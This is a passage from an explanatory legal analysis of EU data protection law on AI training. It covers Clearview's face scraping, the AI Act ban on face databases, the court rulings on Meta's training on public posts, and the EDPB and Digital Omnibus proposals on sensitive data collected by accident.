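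A larger database also produces more wrong matches. Suppose the software mistakes two different people for the same person once in a billion comparisons. A search of 60 billion photographs would then return about 60 wrong matches on average. Blurred pictures from security cameras make errors more likely. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for six days over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after a Louisiana sheriff's office relied on a Clearview match. Investigators are supposed to treat a match as a lead and check it, but Reid's case shows that they do not always do so.

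In European law, usefulness to the police does not by itself give a company a legal basis for processing personal data. In its judgment on Facebook's data collection, the Court of Justice said Meta could not rely on an interest in sharing data with the police to prevent crime, because this was unrelated to its commercial activity. Clearview could answer that serving the police is its commercial activity. It would still have to show that this interest outweighs the rights of people who are not suspected of anything, and it would need an exception under Article 9. A parliament could pass a law that creates such a database with safeguards, but none of the processing for which Clearview was fined was based on such a law.

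In September 2026, Clearview was testing a tool that starts from a face and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

### Europe's ban on building face databases

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited the practice more directly. It bans placing on the market, putting into service for this purpose or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or CCTV footage. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

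A regulator applying this ban does not need to weigh interests or ask whether the person made the picture public. Consent does not exempt the company, and the ban has no exception for the police, unlike the Act's rules on live facial recognition in public places. Whether scraping is "untargeted" depends on whose faces the system looks for. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat scraping as targeted if a system looks only for particular individuals or a defined group, so a crawler that takes every face from a single social network is presumably still untargeted.

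The ban leaves several things out:

- **Searching.** It covers systems that create or expand a database. A police force that searches an existing one must look to other rules, chiefly data protection law.
- **Other biometric data.** A company that collects voices from public videos to identify speakers is not scraping facial images.
- **Training sets.** The Commission's guidelines exclude collections that nobody uses to recognise people, such as pictures for training an image generator. CommonPool therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although someone could use it to build a face database.
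- **Work done entirely abroad.** The Act applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU, to users established there and to foreign companies if the output is used there. Clearview scrapes from the United States for agencies that use the results outside the EU, so it may escape the Act even when the faces are European.

The GDPR reaches further in this respect because whether it applies can depend on where the people in the pictures are, and the authorities that fined Clearview relied on that. The AI Act's ban should have more effect on face search engines that sell to people in Europe, since they have customers and income there to lose. European authorities already have findings and orders against Clearview but lack a way to enforce them.

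## Meta's use of public posts to train AI

Meta runs its European business from Dublin, so EU courts and authorities can enforce their decisions against it. Clearview can ignore European fines because it has no office or assets in Europe. Meta also doesn't need a crawler to collect posts for training, because they are already on its servers. In May 2025, a German court let Meta train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, including what those posts reveal about other people's health or religion. Three months later, another German court thought that training on this information about other people was probably illegal.

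### The first plan and the relaunch

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator under the GDPR, that it wanted to train its language model on the data of adult users in Europe. In June it told the users that training would start on 26 June. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch calls Meta's e-mails cryptic and recalls that media outlets had to publish instructions for finding the objection form.

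Schrems's organisation noyb complained to the authorities of 11 EU countries. It argued that Meta's new privacy policy would cover posts that were never public. Meta replied that it would use only public content and nothing from the accounts of minors. The DPC still asked for a delay, and Meta postponed the training.

In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. The EDPB adopted an opinion on 17 December accepting that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training on personal data. Meta then revised its plan, the DPC made further recommendations, and on 14 April 2025 Meta announced that training would start on 27 May. The DPC did not forbid the training, but told Meta to report in October on how well its safeguards worked.

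The new plan covered conversations with Meta's AI and the public content of adults, going back to when each person opened an account. The public content included profile pictures, comments, activity in public groups, and photos and videos with their metadata. As a safeguard, Meta broke the material into unstructured pieces and de-identified details such as names, phone numbers and card numbers. It left faces visible in photos, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

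Users could keep their posts out of Meta's AI training by making them private or by filling in an objection form. DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog urges Instagram users about Meta’s AI plans* (2025) reports that the Dutch data protection authority urged people to object if they did not want Meta to use their posts. But the form covered only what people had posted on their own accounts, so someone whose friend had written about her illness depended on the friend to object. On its information page, which Pesch reproduces, Meta warned users who objected that it might still train on data about them that others had posted publicly. Schools, companies and other institutions could not object for their accounts.

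### How the Cologne court weighed the interests

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied for an injunction on 12 May 2025. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day. Its written reasons appeared on 27 May, the day Meta began the training. Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment.

Meta did not have consent, so the judges examined whether it could rely on legitimate interest. They accepted that commercial aims can be legitimate interests. Meta had described a specific product, an assistant that would know regional customs, answer questions, and help plan a holiday or draft a text.

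The association argued that Meta did not need the posts, since it could train on anonymised or synthetic data, or on conversations with its AI alone. Meta had to prove the need, but in urgent proceedings it only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. The judges saw no alternative reliable enough. They also remarked that web scraping would be much more intrusive, because Meta's safeguards would not apply to data collected that way. A developer that trains on scraped pages therefore cannot simply rely on this part of the ruling.

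In balancing the interests, the judges asked what users could expect. They held that people had to reckon with AI training only for posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, the starting date in Meta's first announcement. Meta pointed out that AI companies commonly scrape the web, but the judges replied that an industry's habits, which may themselves be abusive, do not determine what people may legitimately expect. (Hamburg's data protection commissioner, whom the court heard as Meta's local supervisor, preferred a later date, 27 May 2025.)

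Meta nevertheless won on the older posts because users could still hide them or object. The judges also thought the harm would be small, because anyone could already read the posts or find them through a search engine, and a fact that occurs once in a huge dataset will probably not reappear in a model's answers. They acknowledged that models sometimes memorise data and that removing it afterwards is difficult. Meta assured them that it would leave deleted data out of later training runs, so that the information would gradually fade.

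People who appear in someone else's posts could not hide those posts or object. The judges acknowledged this but ruled for Meta here too, because they considered the intrusion slight and any specific disadvantage unlikely, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. They also counted in Meta's favour the EU AI Act's aim of making Europe a leader in trustworthy AI.

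### Special categories in users' posts

None of this was enough to justify processing special categories of data, which requires more than a legitimate interest. The judges were certain that the training set would include such data. They also quoted the paragraph from the Bundeskartellamt case under which one protected item can make it unlawful to process a whole dataset.

The Cologne court held that what users had revealed about themselves fell under the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, because the average user must know that anyone can read a public post and that search engines can find it. This is more lenient than the Court of Justice's test, which requires a clear choice by the user. An adult's Instagram account is public by default, and the Cologne court did not ask whether a given user had ever looked at that setting. Meta can show what an average user must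 know far more easily than what millions of individual users decided.

The derogation could not cover facts about other people, because the court described it as a waiver and nobody can waive protection on another person's behalf. Some German commentators would solve the problem by applying Article 9 only to companies that look for sensitive facts. The judges conceded that the Court of Justice had ruled this out by holding that the controller's purpose does not matter.

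The Cologne court relied instead on *GC and Others*, where the Court of Justice had let a search engine wait for a request before checking a link for protected data. The Cologne court applied the same approach to AI training. If a developer is not targeting special categories of data, the ban on processing them takes effect only once the person concerned asks for their data to be removed from the post or the training set. The judges called this "activation".

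The judges gave several reasons for the transfer. The Court of Justice's strict rulings had concerned personalised advertising and orders for medicine, which they found too different from AI training. They reasoned that a literal reading of Article 9 would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU, because every large dataset contains protected facts. They also held that the legislature knew, when it passed the AI Act, that developers need vast amounts of data and often scrape it. Since it wrote no exception for this, they concluded that it must have assumed such training was lawful.

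### Children in adults' posts

Meta excluded minors' accounts from the training, but the judges recognised that adults, schools, kindergartens and clubs post pictures of children. They gave children's photographs as an example of sensitive material and said they had taken the protection of minors into account, though this did not change the outcome. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* notes that this part of the decision is open to criticism.

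If the parent of the girl with epilepsy had written on a public Facebook page instead of a blog, the parent could have kept the post out of the training by objecting. Without an objection, the ban on processing the girl's diagnosis would have no effect until someone asked for its removal on her behalf. For a seven-year-old, that would normally be the parent who published it. There was no objection form for a picture on a kindergarten's page, and the family would first have to know that the picture was there.

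Pesch adds that children who give a false age when they sign up count as adults, and that Meta has no effective way to protect them. Article 6(1)(f) requires particular care with children's data, so one would expect the court to explain why children who cannot object should get no more protection than adults who cannot.

### The limits of an urgent ruling

Because this was an injunction case, the judges examined the law and the facts only summarily. They said that they could not refer a question to the Court of Justice in such proceedings, but that a court would have to consider a referral in a full trial. The losing side cannot appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling does not bind other courts. According to PwC Deutschland's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* (2025), it was up to the consumer association to bring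 the main proceedings.

The evidence was also weak. The judges relied partly on written statements by a Meta product manager, which Pesch says lacked the form German law requires for sworn statements. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them from the association's side, told her that the judges had seemed ready to rule against Meta, at least under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine data from their services. But the court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set is not "combining" them, because Meta does not link a person's accounts on the two services. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, and Pesch does not claim to know why these judges did.

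The Hamburg commissioner had announced at the hearing that he would try to stop the training in Germany. He dropped the plan after the ruling, for the sake of a consistent European approach.

### Is Meta like a search engine?

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable". Pesch mainly objects that the court in effect allowed Meta to process special categories of personal data on the basis of legitimate interest alone.

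The comparison with Google is also open to challenge, because Google links to other people's pages, whereas Meta runs the pages itself. Meta sets the terms, stores the posts, designs the privacy settings, and can message every user. It alone decided to turn the posts into training data, and it could have left out photographs or posts from before June 2024. People can search CommonPool, but nobody outside Meta can search Meta's training set, so a protection that applies only on request will seldom take effect.

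The argument from the AI Act is even weaker. The Cologne judges noted that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, but then drew a conclusion about the GDPR from the Act's silence. The legislature may have said nothing because it thought the GDPR already answered the question. Where it did want developers to use special categories of data, to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, it wrote an express provision with conditions.

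There are serious counterarguments. Meta knows its users, but it has no way to ask the strangers they mention for consent, and often cannot tell who those strangers are. Google has the same problem. Deleting every post that might reveal a protected fact about somebody would remove a large share of ordinary conversation, and a strict reading of Article 9 would affect companies that scrape the web at least as much as Meta. The EDPB, whose draft on scraping also builds on *GC and Others*, evidently does not want a general ban on training. Pesch concedes that Meta's announcement and objection form gave users more control than rival companies did. Users of X, for example, mostly learned from a viral post that its owner was training the model Grok on their tweets.

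Commercial lawyers welcomed the result. The international law firm Freshfields (2025) found the dismissal convincing. Valentino Halim of the firm Oppenhoff told heise online that it was business-friendly, but that parts of the reasoning were surprising and the Court of Justice might not support it.

The practical reply is stronger than the legal one. If Article 9 makes useful training impossible, the legislature has a reason to change it. It is less clear that judges may do so, particularly after the Court of Justice refused to make the ban depend on a company's purpose. The Cologne court's rule does depend on purpose, because it applies only where the processing is untargeted.

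### Schleswig and Amsterdam

On 27 June 2025 the Dutch foundation SOMI filed another application with the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025). The court rejected it on 12 August because SOMI had waited too long. Most German courts allow about a month after an applicant learns of a practice, and SOMI had known of Meta's plans for more than ten weeks.

The judges nevertheless commented on the substance. Meta had admitted an extremely low probability that its model might output personal data about private individuals. The judges inferred that such data must be in the model, and so in the training set too. They thought that Meta was in all probability breaching Article 9 where users had posted protected facts about people without accounts, and that no weighing of interests could justify this. They added that people cannot find out whether the training set includes them, as they can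 with search engines.

These remarks contradict the Cologne ruling on its most important point. But the court did not need them to decide the case, so they have no more binding force than the Cologne ruling. *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case* (Tar, 2025) reports that Meta denies any breach and that SOMI announced it would continue.

An individual had more success in the Netherlands. On 19 June 2025 an Amsterdam court barred Meta from using his data until the end of the main proceedings. He had objected to Meta's plan to merge his data across its services and train AI on them, and he argued that Meta needed his prior consent. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* explains that the judges did not decide whether the training was lawful. They found the matter urgent because Meta could not reverse its use of the data, and they did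 not understand why the company was resisting when it had promised the Dutch authority to respect objections. The order protects one man who had already objected, so it does little for people who do not know their data are involved.

No court appears to have asked the Court of Justice how Article 9 applies to AI training. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), the first generative AI case to reach the Court concerns copyright. A Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its Gemini model, and on 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised that copyright law generally permits training on protected works. That case dates from 2025 and still awaits judgment, so an answer to a data protection question referred now would be unlikely before 2028.

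### Brazil's suspension order

Unlike the DPC, which had relied on persuasion, Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) formally ordered Meta on 2 July 2024 to stop using personal data to train generative AI. It threatened a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta did not comply. The order came days after Meta's new privacy policy took effect in Brazil.

The ANPD objected to Meta's use of legitimate interest, which Brazilian law, like the GDPR, does not accept as a basis for processing sensitive data. It also found that Meta gave users too little information, made it too hard to object, and processed the data of children and teenagers without proper safeguards.

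The authority lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta presented a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by e-mail and in its apps, and to offer a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use. Meta could not use data from the accounts of under-18s until the authority reached a final decision.

As in Europe, Meta may train on adults' public posts in Brazil if it informs them and lets them object. Brazil also secured a form for non-users, who had nothing comparable in Europe. The condition on minors applies to their accounts, so it apparently does not help a child who appears in an adult's photograph.

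### The Irish authority in 2026

In September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) defended its cooperative approach in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. The report describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The DPC talks to companies before they start processing data so that it can influence a product's design before it launches in Europe. The report records a marked increase in such talks about AI, partly because of generative models.

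Through these talks the DPC delayed Meta's training by 11 months and obtained the safeguards that later impressed the court in Cologne. But when a regulator only makes recommendations, affected people have no reasoned decision to challenge. The day before the Cologne hearing, the DPC issued a one-page press release accepting the training if Meta took certain measures. Pesch complains that the release cited no provision of the GDPR and that the judges gave it too much weight.

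The DPC took a firmer line in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026, which concerns AI agents that users connect to their e-mail or messaging services. Several unnamed companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained this way. The DPC told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. The DPC was particularly concerned about the people users correspond with, who are unlikely to know that an agent is reading their messages.

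The statement is less definite on special categories. Companies may use such data for AI training only "in full compliance with the GDPR", and the DPC does not explain what that would require for public posts. The courts in Cologne and Schleswig differ on this point. Several companies have nevertheless committed to leaving special categories out of their training, and the DPC is still negotiating on this. These commitments do not refute the argument, which persuaded the Cologne court, that nobody can keep such data out of a large training set, because a company can exclude a connected health app much more easily than it can find every diagnosis in billions of posts.

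## Europe's proposed rules for sensitive data collected by accident

A crawler has to copy a page before anyone can check it for sensitive data such as a diagnosis, so a strict reading of Article 9 makes almost every large crawl unlawful, however thoroughly the developer removes that data afterwards. The courts in Cologne and Schleswig disagreed about how strictly to read the article.

Two proposals, neither of them final, would settle the question for the whole EU. The EDPB believes that the current GDPR allows developers some accidental collection of sensitive data. The European Commission and the member states want to add a new exception to Article 9.

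### The EDPB's four conditions

The EDPB did not address this question in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, which it issued before Meta began training in Europe. It took up Article 9 on 7 July 2026 in its draft guidelines on web scraping. The public consultation closed on 30 October, and the EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version yet.

The draft builds on *GC and Others*, in which the Court of Justice limited a search engine's duties to what lies within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The EDPB thinks the same limit can apply to a developer that meets four conditions:

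1. The scraping has relevant similarities with the work of a search engine.
2. The developer processes special categories only incidentally and residually, never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to tell whether the scraping will bring in such data, and how much, and therefore to prevent it.
4. The developer takes measures within its power to keep such data from spreading.

The EDPB defines incidental and residual collection as processing that the controller does not intend, but that will happen to some extent despite measures to prevent it. A developer that took no measures therefore cannot call the diagnoses in its corpus residual, even if it never wanted them. The developer has to prove that it meets the conditions, and the EDPB warns against treating *GC and Others* as a general exemption.

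The comparison with a search engine is the vaguest of the four conditions, because the EDPB does not explain which similarities are relevant. AI developers and Google both copy other people's web pages, but Google sends people to the original page, while a developer keeps the text and trains on it. The EDPB presumably does not consider this difference decisive, since no developer could then meet the conditions, and yet it explains in detail what developers must do.

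The condition about intention fits badly with the judgment on Facebook's data collection, in which the Court of Justice held that the ban applies whether or not a company was looking for protected facts. The EDPB could answer that the ban does apply to the developer, and that intention affects only how much the developer must do to comply. But in practice, a developer that meets all four conditions may handle a stranger's diagnosis for a while without any derogation, which is hard to distinguish from an exemption. The Court of Justice allowed Google much the same, so the EDPB has a precedent, though the Court did not explain it very well.

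### What a developer would have to do

The EDPB lists the measures in the order in which a developer builds and uses a model, and treats them as a minimum.

Before collecting anything, the developer should define precise criteria for what it wants, filter out special categories of data and exclude websites that by their nature contain such data. After collection, it should delete any such data that got through, either immediately or as soon as it identifies the data. It should also delete data when a person asks and makes it plausible, without having to prove it, that Article 9 covers the data.

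During development, the developer should prevent people from extracting special-category data from the model, and test how well the model resists privacy attacks, which are attempts to make it reveal its training data. The developer should also filter the output so that the finished system does not show users protected facts. Once the system is in use, the operator should monitor the output constantly. If a protected fact appears, the operator should strengthen the filter or block the prompts that produced it.

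These duties go well beyond what the Court of Justice asked of Google, which may wait for a request before acting, and beyond what the Cologne court asked of Meta. If the crawler has copied the blog post about the girl with epilepsy, the EDPB expects the developer to have tried to avoid collecting it, to delete it if a later check finds it, and to stop the model from repeating it if the first two steps fail, even if nobody complains.

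The draft gives no figure for how much sensitive data can remain and still count as residual. In the earlier example of 10 billion documents, a filter that caught 99% of the sensitive ones still missed a million. A developer might call these residual because they are 0.01% of the corpus. A regulator might reply that a million people's health records are too many to be residual in the ordinary sense of the word, and the EDPB's definition would not settle the disagreement.

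The EDPB requires measures to match the best techniques available rather than meet a fixed figure, and developers must check regularly that they work. A developer that relies on a list of disease names while its competitors use trained classifiers would therefore be in a weak position. As classifiers improve, it also becomes harder to argue that nobody can tell which pages hold protected data, so less collection should count as accidental.

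### Websites for minors and websites that refuse crawlers

The EDPB's advice to exclude sites and social networks used mainly by minors appears twice in the draft, first under data minimisation and then among the minimum measures for special categories. The second placement is a little odd, since being a child is not a special category. But it gives the advice more force, because a developer that scraped a social network for teenagers could lose access to the more lenient rule for the health data it found there.

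Applying the advice would take some judgment, because the EDPB sets no threshold for "mainly" and does not explain how an outsider should find out how old a site's users are.

The EDPB also wants developers to leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping. Site owners can signal their opposition with robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The draft gives two examples of platforms where people upload content. In the first, users can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape their posts because the platform is open, does not prohibit scraping and tells them that others may scrape what they post. In the second, users cannot reasonably expect this because the platform blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training on their data.

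The advice to respect robots.txt does not appear among the measures for special categories. A developer that ignored the file would therefore not breach Article 9 for that reason alone, but it would weaken its claim to a legitimate interest under Article 6, which it also needs. The EDPB treats pages behind a login similarly, suggesting that developers exclude them to limit the effect on the people concerned.

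Whoever runs the site sets these signals. A parent who writes on a large blogging service may have no control over its robots.txt file, and the girl in the post has no say in it. The examples work for people who published their own data and read the platform's notice.

### A crawl, a purchased dataset and a patients' forum

A crawl of the open web fits the conditions best. The developer works much like a search engine, is not looking for sensitive data such as diagnoses, and cannot inspect billions of pages in advance. But the less selective the crawl, the harder it is to show that the developer took proper measures. The EDPB describes untargeted scraping as a crawler following every link it discovers, and notes that this leaves the controller with limited knowledge of what it has collected. A developer that follows every link cannot also define precise criteria for what to collect. To use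 the more lenient rule, it would at least need a list of excluded sites, filters that run during or just after the crawl, and records showing that they worked.

A developer that buys a dataset did none of the copying and is not responsible for how the seller ran its crawler. However, it can scan the whole collection before training, which makes it harder to argue that it had no way of knowing about the sensitive data. The seller's disclosures matter too. Given the warning in CommonPool's datasheet, a developer that trained on that dataset without further checks could hardly claim that the sensitive data were there despite its precautions.

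The draft gives dataset sellers little guidance because it does not address organisations that scrape data only to make it available to others, with no intention of training a model. A nonprofit that publishes an archive of the web would seem to be one of these organisations. The GDPR still applies to the nonprofit if it is within the law's territorial reach, but the EDPB has not explained whether it can rely on *GC and Others*.

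A developer that scrapes a forum for people with multiple sclerosis cannot meet the conditions. Even if it wants only examples of how people give each other advice, it knows before it starts that nearly every post will reveal a diagnosis, and it can easily avoid collecting that data by choosing another site. It would need another exception, such as the one for data that the members have manifestly made public, which would require it to establish whether each member chose to make their diagnosis public.

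The same forum might also turn up in a general crawl because another page links to it. If it is well known, the developer should have excluded it as a site that by its nature contains health data. If it is a small forum the company has never heard of, its posts could count as residual until a filter or a complaint reveals them, and then the developer must delete them. Two companies could therefore hold the same posts and only one be breaking the law, because they obtained them in different ways.

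### Why a trained model is hard to clean

A post is simple to delete from a dataset once someone has found it, but a trained model has no entry for the post. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, a little with each batch of text, so the effect of one page is spread among them.

The surest remedy is to remove the page and retrain the model from scratch, but this costs about as much as the first training. Developers can also try machine unlearning, which alters an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a longer-term option, and as an alternative to filters or retraining if algorithms can one day guarantee that specific data are gone.

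That leaves filters on the output, which the draft relies on heavily. A filter can stop a chatbot from repeating the girl's diagnosis, but the model may still contain it. The filter is part of the finished system, so a developer that lets others download the weights cannot make them use it. A filter can also confuse illness as a topic with a particular person's illness, as the classifiers for training data did. A list of names and diagnoses to block would work better, but the developer would then have to keep a record of the facts it is supposed to delete.

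Opinion 28/2024 explains why it matters whether such data remain. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data from it or obtain them by querying it. Otherwise, the GDPR continues to apply to the model. If the training was unlawful, the authorities can order the developer to delete the affected data, the whole training set or, in serious cases, the model. Developers therefore have a strong reason to look for protected data before training, when removing them is easier.

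### The Commission's new derogation

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a more direct solution as part of the Digital Omnibus. It would add a point (k) to the exceptions in Article 9(2), for processing in the context of developing and operating an AI system or model. A new Article 9(5) would set the conditions. The controller would have to take measures to avoid collecting special categories of data, and remove any it nevertheless finds in its datasets or model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it would have to keep the data from influencing outputs and from reaching third parties.

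The Commission also proposed Article 88c, which would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. This article concerns the legal basis under Article 6 and would not lift the ban on processing special categories of data.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, they asked for the derogation's scope to be clearer but did not reject it. Their concern is understandable, since point (k) alone covers any AI development, and only the conditions and recitals show that it is meant for data collected by accident. They also wanted Article 88c deleted, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which regrets this.

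### What the member states made of it

The member states at first agreed with the two authorities about Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described a compromise text of 15 April that explicitly opposed it. But on 21 October they adopted a negotiating mandate with a new Article 88bis, which would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating AI.

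They kept the derogation for special categories throughout and narrowed it. A compromise text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), shows how the drafters wanted it to work:

- The derogation covers only data that the controller did not plan to process, does not need, and has taken measures to avoid.
- It does not cover special categories that people type into an AI system as prompts. If a user tells a chatbot about her depression, the company cannot treat the message as an accident.
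- The controller must "erase" the data it finds, where the Commission had written "remove".
- If erasure is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, for example because the developer would have to re-engineer the model, the controller must protect the data from further processing, and in particular from use in outputs and disclosure to others.
- The controller must document its assessment and be able to show that its measures work.

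In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) summarises the October mandate, which has the same core. Special categories of data may be present in training data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, make sure it does not appear in outputs or reach third parties.

The duty to delete begins when the company identifies the data, so a company could benefit from not looking. The May text counters this by requiring measures throughout the life of the system and evidence that they work. But a developer that finds a diagnosis before training still has to delete it, while one that finds it afterwards can usually argue that deletion would mean rebuilding the model, and install a filter instead. An authority would have to ask why the developer had not found it earlier.

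A new Article 25a would also treat pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers, as not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. A developer might then buy patients' posts without their usernames and argue that neither Article 6 nor Article 9 applies. The argument would be weak for text copied from the open web, because searching for a sentence often turns up the original post, but stronger for records that were never public.

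### Did Germany vote for the mandate?

Sources disagree about Germany's role in the vote. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. But *AI* (2026), a statement that Schrems's organisation noyb published two days after the vote, attributes the approval of the AI provision to "the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses".

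Rudl's account is more specific because he names the three countries and describes what Germany wanted instead. The German government had asked for an impact assessment and disagreed with parts of the rules on cookies. Cornelißen, who relies on Rudl for the vote, adds that the government considered trade secrets poorly protected. None of these complaints is about AI training, so Germany's vote is poor evidence that the government objects to AI training on personal data. Germany may well have supported Article 88bis and still voted against the package that contained it, which would make both accounts partly right.

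A paper for the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states in federal legislation, calls the planned changes to Article 9 highly problematic because they would allow AI training on particularly sensitive data and on data that could easily be used to discriminate.

### The two proposals compared

Where the October mandate is less detailed, the table uses the Council's May text and marks it as such.

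| | EDPB draft guidelines | Digital Omnibus, Council version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | An interpretation of the present Article 9 | A new derogation in Article 9 |
| Who could use it | Private developers of generative AI that scrape other people's sites or reuse scraped data | Anyone developing or operating an AI system or model |
| Data covered | Incidental and residual | Incidental and residual |
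| Resemblance to a search engine | Required | Not required |
| Before collection | Precise criteria, filters and excluded sites | Appropriate measures to avoid the data (May) |
| Sites used mainly by minors | Exclude them | No specific rule |
| Protected data in a dataset | Delete at once or when identified | Delete when identified |
| Protected data in a trained model | Prevent extraction, filter and monitor outputs, consider unlearning | Delete, or else keep out of outputs and away from third parties |
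| A request from the person | Delete if the request is plausible | No specific rule, but the general rights to erasure and objection apply |
| Data from prompts | Outside the guidelines | Excluded from the derogation (May) |
| Burden of proof | On the developer | On the developer (May) |

The most important practical difference is that the EDPB's draft covers only data from outside the organisation, while the Omnibus has no such limit. The draft would therefore not help Meta with the posts on Facebook and Instagram, although Meta's case produced the leading judgment on the subject.

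The legal form also matters because guidelines do not bind courts, though they show how the authorities intend to enforce the law. The EDPB has to argue that *GC and Others* softens the "en bloc" paragraph of the Bundeskartellamt judgment, and the Court of Justice may disagree. A derogation in the statute would largely remove the objection based on that paragraph for developers that meet the conditions.

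The EDPB gives people whose data is collected more detail than the Council does. It specifies what a filter must prevent and when a developer has to act on a complaint, while the Council mostly leaves the choice of measures to the controller. If the Omnibus passes, authorities could still use the EDPB's list to judge whether a developer's measures were appropriate.

### Is a special rule for AI justified?

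Supporters of the derogation argue that the law should not prohibit what no developer can avoid. The recital in the Council's May text gives the same reason, that the ban should not disproportionately hinder AI. Truth on the Market, which takes a broadly deregulatory position on competition and regulation, recommended adopting both the derogation and Article 88c. The derogation would also answer one objection to the Cologne ruling, because the legislature, rather than a court, would make the exception and set its conditions.

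Noyb objects mainly to Article 88bis, which it argues would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including the use of data about people who have never been customers of an AI company and of messages written decades ago. The Council referred to safeguards, but noyb points out that the right to object in Article 21 and the organisational duties in Article 24 apply anyway. Noyb thinks the American companies that already hold the most data would benefit most, and Schrems calls the plan a "digital expropriation of Europeans".

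The word "automatically" probably goes too far. Cornelißen notes that the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), so the company's interests would still have to outweigh those of the people concerned. Noyb's point about the likely effect on that balance is stronger. Once a statute names AI development as an example of legitimate interest, companies will cite it in disputes, and courts may hesitate to find that interest outweighed. Article 88bis also would not justify keeping anyone's diagnosis, which would still have to fit the narrower derogation.

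Other critics doubt that the GDPR should mention a particular technology. Recital 15 states that protection should be technologically neutral, so that nobody can avoid it by choosing a different technique. Two companies might accidentally copy the same web pages along with the data they wanted, one to train an AI model and the other to compile statistics. Under the Omnibus, only the first would have the new derogation, although the second may put the people on those pages at less risk. Companies would also have a reason to describe their products as AI, and noyb predicts that they will use the rule for any project with some AI component.

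A neutral derogation for accidental processing would not necessarily protect people better, however, because it would be open to every controller, including data brokers and advertisers. Defenders of the AI rule can fairly argue that a risky exception should be limited to the activity that needs it. But that argument depends on the Council having drawn the boundary in the right place, and the definition of AI is rather loose, since it covers both a chatbot and a small scoring program.

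Even some lawyers who advise companies dislike the drafting. According to White, Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster argued that the Commission's original proposals on AI training "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify".

### Using sensitive data on purpose, to correct bias

A separate rule covers developers that need special categories of data. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants may want to check whether the software rejects more people of one ethnic origin than another. To do so, the company has to deliberately collect the ethnic origin of at least some of the people in its test data.

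The AI Act of 2024 already allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and delete the special-category data once they had corrected the bias. An amendment has revised this rule. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, the Council adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026 and it came into force on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that such processing remains lawful only to the extent that it is "strictly necessary".

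People confuse this amendment with the proposal to change the GDPR because both came from the same Commission package, this one from the half often called the AI Omnibus. The bias rule is law and permits deliberate use of sensitive data for one narrow purpose. The proposed derogation in Article 9 of the GDPR would let controllers hold sensitive data they collected by accident, with a duty to delete it. The Council's May text distinguishes the two by stating that the derogation does not apply when the controller needs the special categories for its purpose.

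Both rules could apply to the same data. Suppose a developer finds several thousand posts in its web-scraped corpus in which people mention their religion, and its engineers suggest keeping them to test whether the model treats believers differently. The developer can then no longer treat the posts as accidental, and must either delete them or meet the conditions of the bias rule, including showing that artificial examples would not work as well. Artificial examples usually would, since a tester can write a prompt about an invented Muslim or Catholic without using a real person's post.

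### What Parliament still has to decide

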